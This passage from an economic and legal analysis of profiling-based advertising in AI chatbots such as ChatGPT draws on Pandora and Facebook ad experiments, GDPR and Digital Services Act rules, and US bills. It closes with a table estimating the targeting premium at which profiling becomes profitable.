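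Personal data can help a company find the people who would upgrade. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at their new level within six months, but listening again took over a year to settle. Goli and colleagues report that this later work used machine learning to decide how many ads each person should hear. Moving ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without lowering ad profits, possibly leaving listeners worse off. The targeting premium doesn't include this gain, even though it comes from profiling people.

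In an even longer comparison, Facebook has shown no ads in the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,083 people, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for between $5 and $100. Some of those who accepted later got a real offer. The median person wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

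People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but they showed no sign of leaving more often. The median user in both groups had been on Facebook for over 11 years, slightly longer in the group that saw ads. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study. The survey could also have missed a difference of up to about $3 a month in how much the two groups valued Facebook, which is roughly what Facebook earned from the average user. So the ads could reduce Facebook's value to users by nearly as much as they earn without the study detecting it.

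Facebook users have a strong reason to put up with things they dislike, because their friends are there. ChatGPT users don't have that reason to stay, and card records suggest that switching to another assistant is easy. The share of users lost could therefore be higher for an assistant than for Facebook.

Both experiments varied the number of ads people saw, not the data used to choose them. Profiling might drive away far fewer people than the ads themselves, because most people can't see what data went into an ad. It could keep some people, since an ad for something they want is less annoying. In Google's 2019 test, visitors closed ads more often when Google couldn't personalize them. But an ad that seems to draw on an old conversation with an assistant might upset people much more than a personalized ad on Facebook or Pandora, whose users had not typed out their marriage problems or debts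 to the company choosing the ads.

ChatGPT has provided little direct evidence so far. When OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads hadn't affected trust, it had been showing them for only about six weeks. In August OpenAI said its measures of trust and overall experience had remained strong. OpenAI didn't say in either statement how many people left or used ChatGPT less. The number of weekly users kept growing, but it might have grown faster without ads. Some rivals are betting that ads put people off. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper for the Network Advertising Initiative, notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed advertising as a threat to chatbots.

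If ChatGPT's users react as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, the full effect on Americans won't be visible until at least spring 2027, and later in countries where ads arrived later. A loss of 1% to 2% of use is a reasonable guess for a change that people notice about as much as one more ad an hour, but nobody has measured how people respond to profiling by an assistant.

### What the law rules out

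OpenAI brought ChatGPT's ads to 31 European countries in late August 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Where the GDPR requires consent, profiling raises revenue only from users who agree, so the average premium is *p* times the share who agree.

That share depends heavily on how the company asks. If 88% of people agreed, about the share the travel company's records suggest for European websites in 2018, a 54% premium would average 48% across all users, and the limit in the first row of the table would be 6.0%. If only 18% agreed, the share of Americans who accepted Apple's prompt, the average premium would be about 10% and the limit 1.3%. A clear question with two equally easy answers could therefore reduce the incentive to profile almost as much as a ban would.

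The GDPR usually requires explicit consent to use data about health, religion, political opinions or sexuality for ads. People mention these subjects to assistants all the time, often in the same message as something they want to buy. Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations doesn't avoid the consent requirement if the assistant's memory of those conversations affects ads elsewhere.

The GDPR's maximum fine can cost a publisher less than obeying the law, but it could cost OpenAI more. The fine can reach 4% of worldwide revenue from all sources, or $1.4 billion on the $35 billion that EconoTimes says OpenAI has projected for 2026. Even if ad revenue kept up its post-Cyber Monday pace for a whole year and profiling accounted for 35% of it, profiling would bring in about $1 billion, only part of it from Europe. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the expected cost is much lower.

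Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to people they know with reasonable certainty are minors. This rule may not cover private conversations with an assistant, because lawmakers wrote it for services that spread their users' content to the public. For now, this makes little difference to ChatGPT, because OpenAI said at launch that it wouldn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18.

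Lawmakers in the United States have mostly proposed rules rather than passed them. On 22 January 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI about ads in chatbots. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), he asked whether the companies had made commercial agreements that would affect how they train their chatbots or what products the chatbots recommend. Keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI does, doesn't rule out that kind of influence on training.

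Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, introduced in March, would ban chatbots from showing ads to minors and from profiling them. It would also ban features that encourage minors to spend more time with a chatbot, and would let a chatbot personalize its answers to minors only with recently collected data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). These last two rules would limit how a company can attract young users even if it never sells an ad. In June a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would also ban advertising to children, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

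Other members of Congress want to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Such a ban would do little to change the calculation for a company like OpenAI, which keeps conversations to itself and sells advertisers the chance to reach people. It would matter more to a company with no ads of its own that wanted to make money from its users' conversations.

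State governments have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and includes limits on advertising among its categories. Since May 2025, Utah has barred companies that offer mental health chatbots from advertising products during conversations without disclosing the advertising, and from selling or sharing health information that identifies a user, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). The book experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosure alone would help much, since most people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book.

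### Which numbers matter most

At ChatGPT's current ad revenue, the premium affects the limit most. Using the Chrome figure instead of the lowest estimate raises the limit from 0.5% to 6.8%, a factor of almost 13. Raising ad revenue per user to Google's level while keeping the higher premium multiplies the limit by less than five. Subscriptions lower the limit by a similar factor, since $16 of other revenue per user reduces it from 35% to 6.8%.

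Solving the formula for *p* instead of *c* shows how large the premium has to be for profiling to pay:

| Yearly ad revenue per user without profiling | 1% of users leave | 2% leave | 5% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 7.5% | 15% | 39% |
| $10 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 14% |
| $74 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

*Smallest targeting premium at which profiling pays, with $16 of other revenue per user.*

If profiling drives away 2% of ChatGPT's users today, it is profitable only with a premium of at least 15%. A premium of 4% would be far too small and 54% would be more than enough, so the answer depends on the disagreement that began with the 2019 studies. If ChatGPT earned as much ad revenue per user as Google, even the 4% premium would be enough. The premium would probably also be larger at that point, because a bigger ad business attracts more advertisers to compete for each user.

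As ad revenue per user rises, the gain from profiling grows even faster than the share of users a company would be willing to lose for it. If profiling raised ad revenue by 54% and drove away 2% of users, it would add about 5% to what OpenAI now earns from consumers, or $1.1 billion a year. If OpenAI matched Google's ad revenue per user and kept the same subscription revenue, profiling would add about 42%. Giving up profiling costs OpenAI fairly little while subscriptions bring in six times as much as ads, but would become very expensive if ad revenue ever approached the $100 billion a year that OpenAI has reportedly set as its target.
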